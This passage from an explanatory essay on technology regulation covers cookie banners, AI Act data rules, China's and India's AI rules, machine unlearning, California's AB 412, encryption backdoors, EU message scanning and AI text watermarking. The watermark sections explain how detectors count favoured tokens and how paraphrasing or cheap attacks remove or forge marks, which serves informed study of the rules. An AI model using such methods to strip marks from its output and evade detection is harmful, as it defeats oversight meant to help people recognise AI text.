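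The two sides also disagreed about the economic effect. A study by Implement Consulting Group, which Google commissioned, estimated that a browser-level choice would cut consent by 60 to 65 percent and cost European advertisers €40 billion to €50 billion a year in revenue. It drew on what happened when Apple made iPhone apps ask permission to track people. The privacy organisation noyb replied that the study assumed the signal would turn off tracking everywhere, although the Commission would have let people consent on individual sites. Zimmeck counters that targeted advertisements raise publishers' revenue by only about 4 percent over other advertisements. The two estimates don't directly contradict each other, because the first concerns advertisers' sales and the second the income of sites that carry the advertisements. Neither comes from a European trial of the signal, and its effect would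 depend a good deal on how browsers worded the question.

The Council postponed its decision at the end of June and again failed to agree on 7 October. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) describes the position it settled on 21 October. Sites could store data without consent for six listed purposes, including counting their audience and measuring advertisements matched only to the page. After a refusal, they would have to wait four months instead of six before asking again. The Council's version has no browser signal, though the European Parliament, which had not yet adopted a position, could restore it. Under this version, the library could count its visitors without a banner, while Zalando would still have to ask before sharing data with five advertising companies.

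### Why the banners failed

The rule may have failed because it regulates the wrong thing. The library's case supports this explanation, as does the Council's decision to exempt audience counts, which suggests that better-informed drafters would have exempted them earlier. This explains why there are too many banners, but not why sites set cookies that visitors have rejected, a practice the rule clearly covers.

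A rule about devices may also be easier to check than a rule about tracking, because anyone with a browser can see what a site stores. This let researchers test 97,000 sites, although they had to estimate what each cookie was for. EDRi objects to the new exemptions on similar grounds. If a site may store an identifier for "security", an inspector has to find out what the company later does with it. EDRi would therefore attach technical limits to each exemption, such as a ban on persistent identifiers in audience counts. The library's `counted` cookie would meet that limit, and an outsider could check that it did.

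Weak enforcement accounts for more of the failure. Bruegel notes that many national authorities are short of resources and interpret the rules differently. When an authority did act against a company, it could get results. In January 2022 the French regulator announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because refusing cookies took more clicks than accepting them. Google began adding a "reject all" button that spring. In 2021 noyb sent draft complaints to more than 500 companies, and by its own count they fixed 42 percent of the violations within a month.

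The effect does not seem to have spread far. Nouwens and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that fines or guidance had changed compliance overall. Which company supplied the banner mattered more, accounting for 18 percent of the variation in compliance, and three suppliers held 37 percent of the market. Regulators might therefore achieve more by requiring those suppliers to provide lawful designs than by pursuing websites one at a time.

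Campaigners prefer the third explanation, that industry designed the banners to manipulate people. Noyb's *Kill the Cookie Banner!* argues that the law forbids tracking by default and that the tracking industry invented banners to get around this. It claims that up to 90 percent of people click "yes" although only about 3 percent want tracking. The 3 percent figure is much less certain than the 90 percent figure, because it depends on how a survey words the question. But the legal point is largely right. Since 2018 the GDPR has banned many of the designs that raised consent in the experiments, and the companies that used them had a strong financial reason to do so.

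Lawmakers contributed to this by making consent the only lawful way to track people and letting the companies that wanted consent write the question. Honest banners would have been better, but answering them would still have been too much work. In 2008 Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that reading the privacy policy of every site they visited would take an American about 200 hours a year. Research by Farronato and colleagues, cited by Bruegel, found that people would be better off setting their preferences once for all sites.

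The most consequential technical mistake was probably the expectation, in the 2009 preamble, that browsers would carry people's choices even though nobody was required to build a way to do so. Drafters who understood how browsers worked could have required browser makers to build one then, when far fewer sites depended on banners. California's experience suggests that this would have helped without solving everything. But ignorance does not explain the Council's decision in 2026 to keep the banners, because the member states had a working example and the data protection authorities supported the idea.

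## Setting standards that developers can meet

The 2009 cookie rules relied on a browser setting that no one was required to build. Some AI rules began with the bolder assumption that developers could guarantee results such as flawless data or answers that are always true. Regulators in the European Union, China and India proposed such standards between 2021 and 2024, and all of them later settled for something weaker.

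### Data sets "free of errors and complete"

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have regulated the data used to build and test high-risk systems such as CV sorters. Developers use training data to set a model's weights, validation data to choose between versions and testing data to measure how well the finished model performs. Article 10(3) would have required all three to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete".

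Businesses objected that nobody could meet this requirement. AFME, the lobby for Europe's investment banks, described error-free data as "likely to be unachievable" in its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. ZPP, a Polish employers' association, and its co-signatories asked the EU in their *Joint Letter on AI Proposal* (2021) to require "best efforts" or compliance with "industry standards" instead. In January 2022 the French presidency of the Council of the European Union inserted "to the best extent possible" before "free of errors and complete". The presidency conceded in an explanatory note in the *Presidency compromise text* (2022) that data sets "can never be completely free of errors".

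Baker Botts' *Preparing for the EU AI Act* quotes the European Parliament's different wording from 2023, which called for data that was "relevant, sufficiently representative, appropriately vetted for errors" and as complete as possible. The final *Article 10* keeps Parliament's "sufficiently representative" and the Council's "to the best extent possible". Both depend on the system's intended purpose.

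The original demand was a little less strict than its critics claimed. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that data sets had to meet it only "sufficiently" and in view of the system's purpose. But those qualifications were in the non-binding preamble, so a cautious company would have had to plan for the article as written.

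*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) argues that a company can't clean its data until no errors remain, because finding an error requires knowing the truth. A photograph labelled "cat" is easy to check, but a CV labelled "unsuitable" records a recruiter's opinion. Cleaning also can't fill the gap left by rejected applicants, because nobody knows how well they would have done the job. Even good data become outdated as the job changes.

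Zero errors is also the wrong target. Suppose a CV sorter learns from past applications marked "suitable" or "unsuitable", and let *p* be the true probability that someone with a given CV is suitable. If clerks reverse a fraction *e* of the marks at random, the model learns

*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*

instead of *p*. As long as *e* is below one half, this number is above one half exactly when *p* is. With enough data, a sorter that recommends everyone above 50 percent therefore makes the same recommendations as before. Now suppose that recruiters marked one in five suitable women as unsuitable and made no other mistakes. If the model can tell from a CV that the applicant is a woman, it learns 0.8*p* for her, and she needs a true probability of 62.5 percent to get a recommendation while a man needs 50. If half the applicants are women and half are suitable, only 5 percent of these marks are wrong.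 That data set is cleaner than one with 10 percent of its marks reversed at random, and it does far more harm. The final Article 10 partly reflects this by also requiring developers to look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination and to act against them.

The new wording is harder to enforce, though. An inspector who finds one wrong label can show that a data set is not free of errors, but has no obvious way to show that a company could have done better. The *Text Annotation Handbook* (2023) describes labelling as a trade-off between quality, time and money, and "to the best extent possible" does not specify how much spending is enough. The EU expected technical standards to specify this, but they were late.

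The wording also fits poorly when a company did not collect the data, as with the small firm using GPT-3 discussed earlier. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes the Act's preamble as calling for data that reflect the place and setting in which people will use the system. A firm in Portugal cannot change its rented model's training data, but it can test the model on Portuguese CVs. For high-risk systems built without training a model, the Act already limits the data duties to testing data, though it is unclear whether this covers renting a model.

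### Output that is always "true and accurate"

In April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on generative AI. The draft required output to be "true and accurate" and required providers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data. If a service generated content that broke the rules, the provider had to filter it and, within three months, train the model further so that it would not produce it again.

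The final measures of July 2023 kept the subjects but changed the verbs:

| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers guarantee that it is true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to make it more so |
| Bad output | Filter it, and prevent a repeat through training within three months | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the model by means such as training, and report to the authorities |

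The final text also exempted systems that a developer does not offer to the public in mainland China. Chinese academics and lawyers had openly criticised the draft, but the administration did not publish the comments it received, so outsiders cannot tell whose objections led to the changes. Six other agencies issued the final text jointly with the administration, including those responsible for economic planning, science and industry. These agencies had reasons to want a domestic AI industry, regardless of their views on the technology.

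The draft demanded something that language models cannot deliver because of how they learn. Training adjusts the weights to predict the next piece of text, as in Karpathy's small model. Suppose that a fraction *q* of the web pages containing some phrase continue with a popular myth and the rest continue with the truth. If the model gives the myth a probability *p*, its average error is

−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*),

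which is smallest when *p* = *q*. A model that learns perfectly therefore repeats the myth as often as the web does. Developers train it further to prefer correct answers, which has helped a great deal, but they have no complete list of truths to train it against.

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala showed in 2024 that even if all its training data is accurate, a model with well-calibrated probabilities will invent some facts that follow no pattern, such as strangers' birthdays. It will do so at a rate roughly equal to the share of such facts that appear only once in the training data. In 2025 Kalai and other colleagues added that a model can avoid inventing an answer by admitting that it does not know. A company could therefore have complied with the Chinese draft by building a chatbot that declined nearly every question, though the drafters presumably did not intend this.

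Lowering the error rate also does not guarantee that every answer will be correct. A service that answers ten million questions a day with 99.9 percent accuracy still gives 10,000 wrong answers. The three-month rule had a similar weakness, because further training can teach a model to avoid a bad answer to one question without ensuring that it will do so when the question is reworded.

China later set a standard that developers could meet and inspectors could check. In February 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee told providers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and show that at least 90 percent of the answers were acceptable. The standard allows a model to fail sometimes but limits how often. Most of the risks that the questions cover concern forbidden content, such as threats to the state, and accuracy appears only near the end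 of the list, so the standard mostly serves a purpose other than truthfulness.

### Permission for unreliable models

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory to online platforms on 1 March 2024, a few days after Google's chatbot Gemini had given an unflattering answer about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. The ministry wrote that platforms could offer "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users only with "explicit permission of the Government of India". They also had to label the output as possibly wrong and report within 15 days on what they had done.

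Every language model is unreliable in the sense that it sometimes gives wrong answers. The advisory set no error rate or amount of testing that would exempt a model, and the ministry had no procedure for examining one. Read literally, the advisory required a government licence for every chatbot in the country. Start-up founders and investors, including Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, protested within days. The minister responsible, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, replied that the advisory was meant for large platforms and did not apply to start-ups, although the text did not make that exception.

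On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission and report requirements, kept the label for "under-tested" or unreliable models, and suggested a "consent popup" to warn users. Companies can comply with this version easily, whereas nobody could sensibly satisfy the first, but it may change very little. Europe's experience with cookie banners suggests that most people will click the warning away. It is harder to judge how much the ministry misunderstood the technology. It corrected its text within two weeks of hearing from engineers, but the government had been embarrassed by one chatbot's answer about its leader and may have wanted control over releases however reliable the models were.

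### Erasing a person from a trained model

Lawmakers and developers still disagree about whether companies can honor the right to erasure in a trained model. Article 17 of the GDPR lets people have their personal data deleted in certain circumstances. A company can delete a person's record from a database, but what a language model learned about that person is spread across weights that the model also uses for everything else.

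Regulators disagree on whether the right applies to a model's weights. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model stores no personal data, so people can exercise their rights over a company's files and its chatbot's answers but not over the model. In December 2024 the EU's data protection authorities jointly took a stricter view, writing that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if people are very unlikely to get such data out of it. They added that a regulator may, as a last resort, order a company to delete an unlawfully trained model.

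A developer can comply with a request to delete a person's data in three ways. The most thorough is to remove the data and retrain the model from scratch. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's bill analysis *AB 412* (2026) repeats reports that training GPT-4 occupied about 25,000 chips for nearly 100 days and cost $63 million, which nobody will spend on one request. In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues showed how to reduce the cost by splitting the data into parts, training a separate model on each and letting the models vote, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them. This suits simple classifiers better than language models, which must train on most of their data together to become capable. Leaving the person's data out of the next model is more practical, since developers train new ones regularly. Even then, the new model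 may learn the same facts from pages that nobody asked the developer to remove.

Approximate unlearning changes the existing weights instead. A common technique reverses training on the unwanted text so that the model predicts it less well, while ordinary training on other text limits the damage to the model's other abilities. Researchers judge the result by how closely it matches the model that training without the data would have produced. The formal definition uses the inequality from differential privacy, but ε and δ now limit how much the unlearned model can differ from the retrained one. Mathematicians have proved such a guarantee for some simple models, but developers of large language models have to rely on tests.

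Tests of unlearning methods have been discouraging. In 2024 Pratyush Maini and colleagues trained models on facts about 200 invented authors so they could compare them exactly with models that had never seen those facts. None of the standard unlearning methods worked well. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that when unlearning had to keep a model useful, the model retained about 21 percent of the knowledge it was supposed to lose. When they rounded the weights to four bits, as people often do to run a model on a cheaper machine, the figure rose to 83 percent. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that many rounded to the same values as before. These experiments used small open models, and better methods may exist now, but the results show that a model's failure to answer a question is weak evidence that the information has gone.

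Output filters block certain answers without changing the model's weights. They are inexpensive and take effect at once, but they are imprecise. According to a complaint that noyb filed in Austria in April 2024, ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure, and OpenAI said that it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything else about the person. Filtering by name also affects everyone who shares the name. Filters are useless once a developer has published the weights, because anyone can run the model without the filter.

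A law could set separate requirements for a chatbot's outputs, its future training data, and models that have already been trained. Developers can stop a chatbot from repeating a harmful claim within days, and can keep someone's data out of future training if they keep usable records. Neither developers nor regulators can yet confirm that a person's data no longer affects a large model. The same difficulty could arise under the AI Act if a provider who repairs faulty data under Article 10 must also remove its effect on models already trained with it. *Position: Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (2025) raises the question of whether Article 10 requires this, but sets it aside.

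### Listing the copyrighted works in training data

California's AB 412 proposed making developers disclose what they had trained a model on, rather than remove it. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill in February 2025 for artists and writers who suspected that developers had trained on their work. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 412* (2025) describes an early version that would have required developers to document every registered work they had used and its owner, and to give any owner who asked a comprehensive list within seven days. Industry groups called this "manifestly impossible".

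Their objection to that version was reasonable, because to list every registered work, a developer would have to examine billions of web pages and find out whether anyone had registered each text or picture. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, adds in *California's AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible* (Mullin, 2026) that the Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of works, and that software companies can register code without showing it to the public.

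The task becomes much easier if the owner supplies the work, because the developer then only has to search its own files for a match. Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed doing this with approximate fingerprints, which engineers have used for decades to find near-copies. In a simple version, a program slides a 50-word window along a text, converts each passage into a number, and keeps only the numbers that pass an arbitrary test, which one in a hundred does. A 90,000-word novel leaves about 900 numbers. The owner sends these to the developer, which compares them with numbers computed the same way from its training data, so neither side hands over any text.

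A rough calculation supports Zhao's claim that the burden is small. The Senate committee's analysis puts GPT-4's training data at about 10 trillion words. Keeping one number in a hundred leaves 100 billion numbers, or about 800 gigabytes at eight bytes each, which fits on a single disk. The method is less reliable for excerpts. A 200-word quotation contains 151 windows, and the chance that at least one of their numbers is kept is 1 − 0.99¹⁵¹, or about 78 percent.

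Industry groups replied that developers clean, reformat and divide their data, and do not train on all of it. Reformatting is a minor obstacle for text, since both sides can apply the same cleaning before they compute the fingerprints. But a match shows only that a work was in the files, not that the model learned from it. Some developers may also lack the files. The Senate committee quotes a finding that many companies avoid documenting their training data, even internally, because they fear what they would find. In those cases, companies cannot comply, partly because they chose not to keep records.

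The committee hearings changed the bill a good deal. In March 2025 Bauer-Kahan accepted fingerprints and "reasonable efforts" in place of a complete inventory, and the Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 16 that May. She then cancelled its first Senate hearing, which delayed it until 2026. In June 2026 the Senate's privacy committee removed the duty to document works in advance. The last version, in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026), required developers to accept requests from owners and search in good faith within 30 days. An owner could sue for $1,000 per violation, but only after giving the developer 30 days to correct it.

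The bill did not become law. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2026) records that the committee held it on 13 August, and WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) confirms that the legislative session has since ended. Impossibility does not explain this defeat well, because the final version required only a search that existing tools could largely perform. Opponents had other objections, including the risk of lawsuits, the burden on small developers and a possible conflict with federal copyright law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412* (2026) found that the bill probably did not break the federal act's express limits on state law, but left open whether a court would see it as an obstacle to the act's purpose.

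### Why the EU postponed its high-risk duties

Article 10 and the other duties on high-risk AI systems have not yet taken effect. The AI Act originally set them to apply from August 2026 to systems on its list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Council adopted in June 2026, postponed those dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

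The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The Act's duties are general, and the EU relies on European standards bodies to turn them into specifications. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply. The Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, but when it proposed the delay in November 2025, only one draft, on quality management, had gone out for public comment. The 2022 revision had made the data duty achievable by requiring compliance "to the best extent possible" and leaving a future standard to define what that meant. Companies still had no official answer on how much they had to check their data.

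The Commission's original mechanism fits this explanation. Duties for the listed uses would have started six months after a finding that standards and other support were ready, and duties for products twelve months after, with final dates by which both would apply regardless. That design would have been reasonable if the standards had been the only concern. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, which give companies certainty but apply even if the standards are late again.

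The Act never required companies to use standards, however. A company may show compliance in other ways, and the Commission may write its own specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver, though it did not use that power. The Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and many member states were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the Act. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused at first but proposed a delay four months later.

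In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the EU asks too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only "bought (itself) more time", with changes that were "more cosmetic than real". That may be too dismissive, since a company can do little with a duty to use its best efforts until someone describes what those efforts look like. But the delay looks like a political choice as well as a technical one. If the standards had been ready in 2025, companies would have lost their best argument for postponement but would probably still have wanted it.

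## Mandating a technical mechanism: encryption access and AI watermarks

A duty to use data that are as complete as possible lets developers choose the method, but other laws require a particular mechanism. Since the 1990s several governments have sought encryption that the police can open but criminals cannot. Since August 2026 the EU has required AI companies to put a machine-readable mark in their systems' output. Both mechanisms have to keep working when people try to defeat them.

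### A telephone chip with a spare key

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. Encryption scrambles a message with a key, a secret number that the receiver needs to unscramble it. Clipper's keys were 80 bits (binary digits) long, compared with 56 in the government's existing standard, so the encryption itself was strong. But the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, designed each chip to have its own permanent key, and two government offices were each to hold half of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent that call's key, encrypted so that the permanent key could unlock it. Police with a court order could collect both halves, recover the call's key and listen.

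Buying the Clipper chip was voluntary, but the Clinton administration hoped that government orders would make it cheap and popular. Cryptographers complained that they could not check the encryption method because the NSA kept it secret. Foreign customers had little reason to buy telephones that American officials could open, and criminals could use PGP, a free encryption program released in 1991. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, which made telephones containing the chip, showed that users could keep Clipper's encryption while disabling the police's access. The NSA could probably have fixed that flaw, but it could not make people buy the chip, and the government had given up on it by 1996.

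### The 40-bit export limit

During the same years, American companies needed a licence to export strong encryption. From 1992, they could easily get permission to export mass-market software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else.

A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tries a million keys a second gets through them all in about 13 days, and on average finds the right one in half that time. Each extra bit doubles the work. The same computer would need about 2,300 years to try every 56-bit key and about 10²⁵ years to try every 128-bit key.

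The 40-bit limit on exported encryption was useful to the NSA because it could search through the possible keys faster than other people, but anyone with enough computers can do the same search. A thousand computers that each test a million keys per second can try every 40-bit key in 18 minutes. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message from Netscape's export version in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

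The NSA's experts understood the mathematics, but the export limit wrongly assumed that Americans controlled the supply of strong encryption. Researchers had published strong methods, and foreign companies could sell products that used them. The government relaxed the limits in stages and removed most of them for retail software in January 2000. In 2015 researchers found that about a third of websites with trusted security certificates still accepted the weak export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

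### Why a key for the police is a weakness for everyone

With end-to-end encryption, which Signal and WhatsApp use, only the phones of the people in a conversation hold the keys, so the company passes on messages it cannot read. To give the police access, an app could encrypt each message's key twice, once for the recipient and once for the government. The government would then hold a single secret that could decrypt every message sent with the app. Anyone who stole that secret could read everybody's messages, not just those on one phone, because decryption works the same way for a thief as for an officer with a warrant.

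Harold Abelson and 14 other computer scientists described further problems with police access in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015). Modern apps delete each key soon after using it, so someone who records encrypted messages today and seizes the phone next month still can't read them. Police access would remove that protection, because someone would have to keep a usable key. It would also make the software more complicated, and complicated software has more flaws. If one country gets access, others where the app is popular will ask for it too.

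Intruders have gained access to the wiretapping equipment that many countries require in telephone networks. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used this equipment in Vodafone's Greek network to listen to about a hundred people, including the prime minister. In 2024, American officials reported that hackers working for China had got into the systems that phone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. Officials then advised people who might be targets to use end-to-end encryption.

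Governments reply that they have never asked for perfect safety. They argue that Apple already guards a secret key that could compromise every iPhone, the one that proves a software update is genuine, and that people accept this risk. This is a good argument, but Apple uses its key only when it releases software, whereas police forces would need theirs many times a day. In 2018 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, proposed that the company instead silently add an officer to a suspect's conversation, which would leave the encryption untouched. But the app would have to mislead its users about who was in the conversation, and anyone who took control of the company's servers could use the same feature.

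The benefit to the police is also uncertain. The FBI repeatedly said it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones in the 2017 financial year. It admitted in 2018 that it had counted wrongly, and *The Washington Post* reported that the real number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Police can sometimes break into a suspect's phone without mandated access. This puts only that phone at risk, but it gives police a reason to let flaws go unrepaired.

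Most experts on both sides accept the same mathematics but disagree about how likely the secret is to leak and how many crimes access would solve. The only technical misunderstanding is the belief that a company could build a key that only the good side can use.

### Laws in Australia and Britain

In July 2017, a journalist asked Australia's prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, whether mathematics would defeat his plans for access to encrypted messages. He replied that "the only law that applies in Australia is the law of Australia". The act that Parliament passed in December 2018 was more careful than his remark. Agencies can ask a company for help, order it to use an ability it already has, or order it to build a new one. They cannot make it introduce a "systemic weakness", which the act defines as one affecting a whole class of technology rather than one aimed at a particular person's device.

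In principle, this limit addresses the main objection, but its definition is hard to apply. Suppose the police ask a messaging company to write an update that copies one suspect's messages. Only the suspect would receive it, but the company could then send the same code to anyone. The act remains in force. Police annual reports from its early years recorded mostly voluntary requests, so courts have had little occasion to decide what the limit means.

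In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple, under a 2016 surveillance law, to provide access to customers' end-to-end encrypted backups. Instead of building a way in, Apple withdrew the encryption option from British customers in February. The American government announced in August that Britain had dropped the demand, but newspapers reported in October that Britain had issued a new order covering only British users. The first order left law-abiding British customers with less protection, while criminals could switch to other software.

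The Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, require a service to use "accredited technology" to find child abuse images, including in private messages. Signal and WhatsApp threatened to leave the UK. In September 2023 a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom would use the power only where it was technically feasible. Ofcom cannot use it until ministers approve minimum standards of accuracy, and it began consulting on those standards in December 2024. Ofcom can also order a company to try to develop suitable technology. The clause is therefore partly meant to force the development of new technology, and the government kept it after two years of hearing from cryptographers, so ignorance is a poor explanation for it.

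### The EU's message-scanning proposal

In May 2022, the European Commission proposed letting authorities order services to search messages for child abuse images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes. The proposal covered encrypted messages, which a service cannot read, so the search would have to run on each user's phone before the app encrypts anything.

How well such a search works depends on what it looks for. A program finds known images by comparing each picture's fingerprint with a list. *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), a Chinese-language guide to the negotiations from the privacy community anoni.net, cites the Internet Watch Foundation's view that this matching is effective and protects privacy. Detecting new images or grooming requires a learned model, which makes mistakes. If Europeans sent a billion pictures a day and the model wrongly flagged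 one in a thousand, it would report a million innocent pictures daily.

By late 2026 the negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), the same community's English guide. An interim regulation, valid until April 2028, lets services scan unencrypted messages voluntarily. The Council had already dropped the explicit duty to scan in November 2025, as Tsai (2025) reported in *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate*.

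The remaining dispute is mostly about how much scanning is proportionate. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) describes a choice between letting services scan all users voluntarily and making them scan suspects. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament wants a judge to approve each search. A leaked German cable cited in the Chinese guide shows that at least nine governments favour voluntary searches for known images, new images and grooming. Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against untargeted scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), a campaigner's account. The negotiators hoped to finish on 8 December, but *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that important points were still open six days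 earlier.

In the German cable, France's representative described the exclusion of encrypted messages as a concession to Parliament, so the exclusion is not evidence that cryptographers persuaded the governments.

### Two laws on marking AI output

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of AI systems to ensure that synthetic audio, images, video and text carry a machine-readable mark and are "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on sale have until 2 December. The EU published the law granting that extension on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, and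 source code and very short outputs fall outside the duty, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how companies can comply. According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The code requires a hidden mark in plain text longer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words), but acknowledges that marks may be less reliable in the shorter of these texts.

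California's AI Transparency Act took effect at the same time, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes. It requires developers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, and to offer the public a free detector. It does not require them to mark text.

### How a detector counts words

A language model usually chooses each token by a weighted random draw. In 2023 John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a way to hide a watermark in those draws. Before each draw, the program uses a secret key and the previous token to select part of the vocabulary, typically a quarter or a half, and slightly raises the probability of the selected tokens. The selection changes with every token, so a reader does not see any word appearing unusually often.

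Someone writing without the key will pick favoured tokens about γ of the time by luck. A detector that has the key rebuilds the favoured set for each token, counts the favoured tokens *g* among the total *T*, and calculates how far the count is from what luck would produce:

*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(γ(1 − γ)*T*).

When γ = 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 tokens contains about 100 favoured tokens by chance. If the detector counts 130, *z* is 30/√50, or about 4.2, which an unmarked text would reach roughly once in 70,000 times. A text of 20 tokens with 13 favoured ones has the same share, 65 percent, but its *z* is only 3/√5, or about 1.3. About one unmarked text in eight would score that high, so the result is inconclusive.

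Rewriting weakens the mark faster than one might expect, because changing a token also changes the favoured set for the next one. If someone replaces a third of the tokens at random, the mark survives only in adjacent pairs where both tokens are unchanged, which make up (2/3)², or four ninths, of all pairs. The expected share of favoured tokens falls from 65 to about 57 percent, and *z* for 200 tokens falls from 4.2 to 1.9. Reaching the original *z* would take about 1,000 tokens.

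Experiments with real rewriting agree fairly well with this. In a second study in 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that after people paraphrased a marked text, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to identify it at a false alarm rate of one in 100,000. The same year, Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved that no watermark can survive an attacker who can make small changes to a text and judge whether each version is still good. In 2024, Nikola Jovanović and colleagues spent less than $50 to learn enough about several published schemes to remove their marks or forge them in other text. These studies tested older schemes, but better language models have since made paraphrasing easier.

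### The dispute over Claude's watermark

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that its Claude models would mark their text worldwide, because it had no durable way to limit the mark to Europe. The News International's *Claude’s invisible watermarks on AI-generated text spark users backlash* (2026) reports that users complained. In *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, the technology writer Gruber (2026) argued that a writing tool should not give up any clarity or quality to embed hidden clues, and objected to Anthropic's assurance that the mark changed neither.

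Anthropic replied in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that the mark changes only the source of the randomness used to choose words. Claude's method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, and derives from a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson's rule shows how a program can leave a mark without favouring any word overall. Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 0.6 and "overcast" 0.4. The program uses the key and the preceding words to calculate a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate, say 0.5 for "grey" and 0.7 for "overcast". It then picks the word with the largest *r*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the word's probability. "Grey" scores 0.31 and "overcast" 0.41, so it writes "overcast". Over many different contexts, it still writes "grey" 60 percent of the time.

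The detector recalculates *r* for each word in a text. Unmarked words average 0.5. Words the program chose average 1/(1 + *p*), which is 0.71 for "overcast" but 0.5 for a word to which the model gave a probability of 1. The watermark therefore builds up in free prose but hardly at all in sums, exact quotations and most code.

Gruber's objection is strong against the favoured-set design, which pushes a model towards words it would otherwise choose less often. It is weaker against Anthropic's design, because a random draw would have decided between the same words anyway. A fixed key could still make repeated answers too similar, so developers have to guard against that. Google gave watermarked answers to some Gemini users and found no significant difference between their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and those for unmarked answers. Such ratings are crude by a professional writer's standards,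 but Gruber argues from principle and doesn't measure any loss of quality.

A more practical worry is that people will misread a positive result. Southern (2026) notes in *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code* that marks can appear on human writing that Claude has edited. If a student writes an essay in Portuguese and has Claude translate it into English, Claude chooses every English word, so the essay carries a full mark. A teacher who treats that mark as proof of cheating would be wrong, even though the detector worked perfectly. A light proofread leaves few marked words and will probably go undetected. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* acknowledges that a negative result doesn't show that a person wrote the text, because the model may be unmarked or someone may have reworded the passage.

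Neither of Anthropic's two explanations gives error rates. In early December its text detector was in private preview, open to regulators, journalists, researchers and some other approved organisations. The code allows this restriction because results for plain text may mislead people. Opening the detector to everyone would also let someone keep rewording a passage until it was no longer flagged. But the law is meant to help ordinary people recognise AI output, and most of them can't use the detector.

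Other companies' progress is uneven. According to Search Engine Journal, Google marked text from its Gemini app in August, while OpenAI's page on the subject listed images and audio but not text. The code requires signatories to make their detectors work together by February 2027. Freshfields says this is meant to spare people from trying each company's detector in turn.

### Why images are easier to mark

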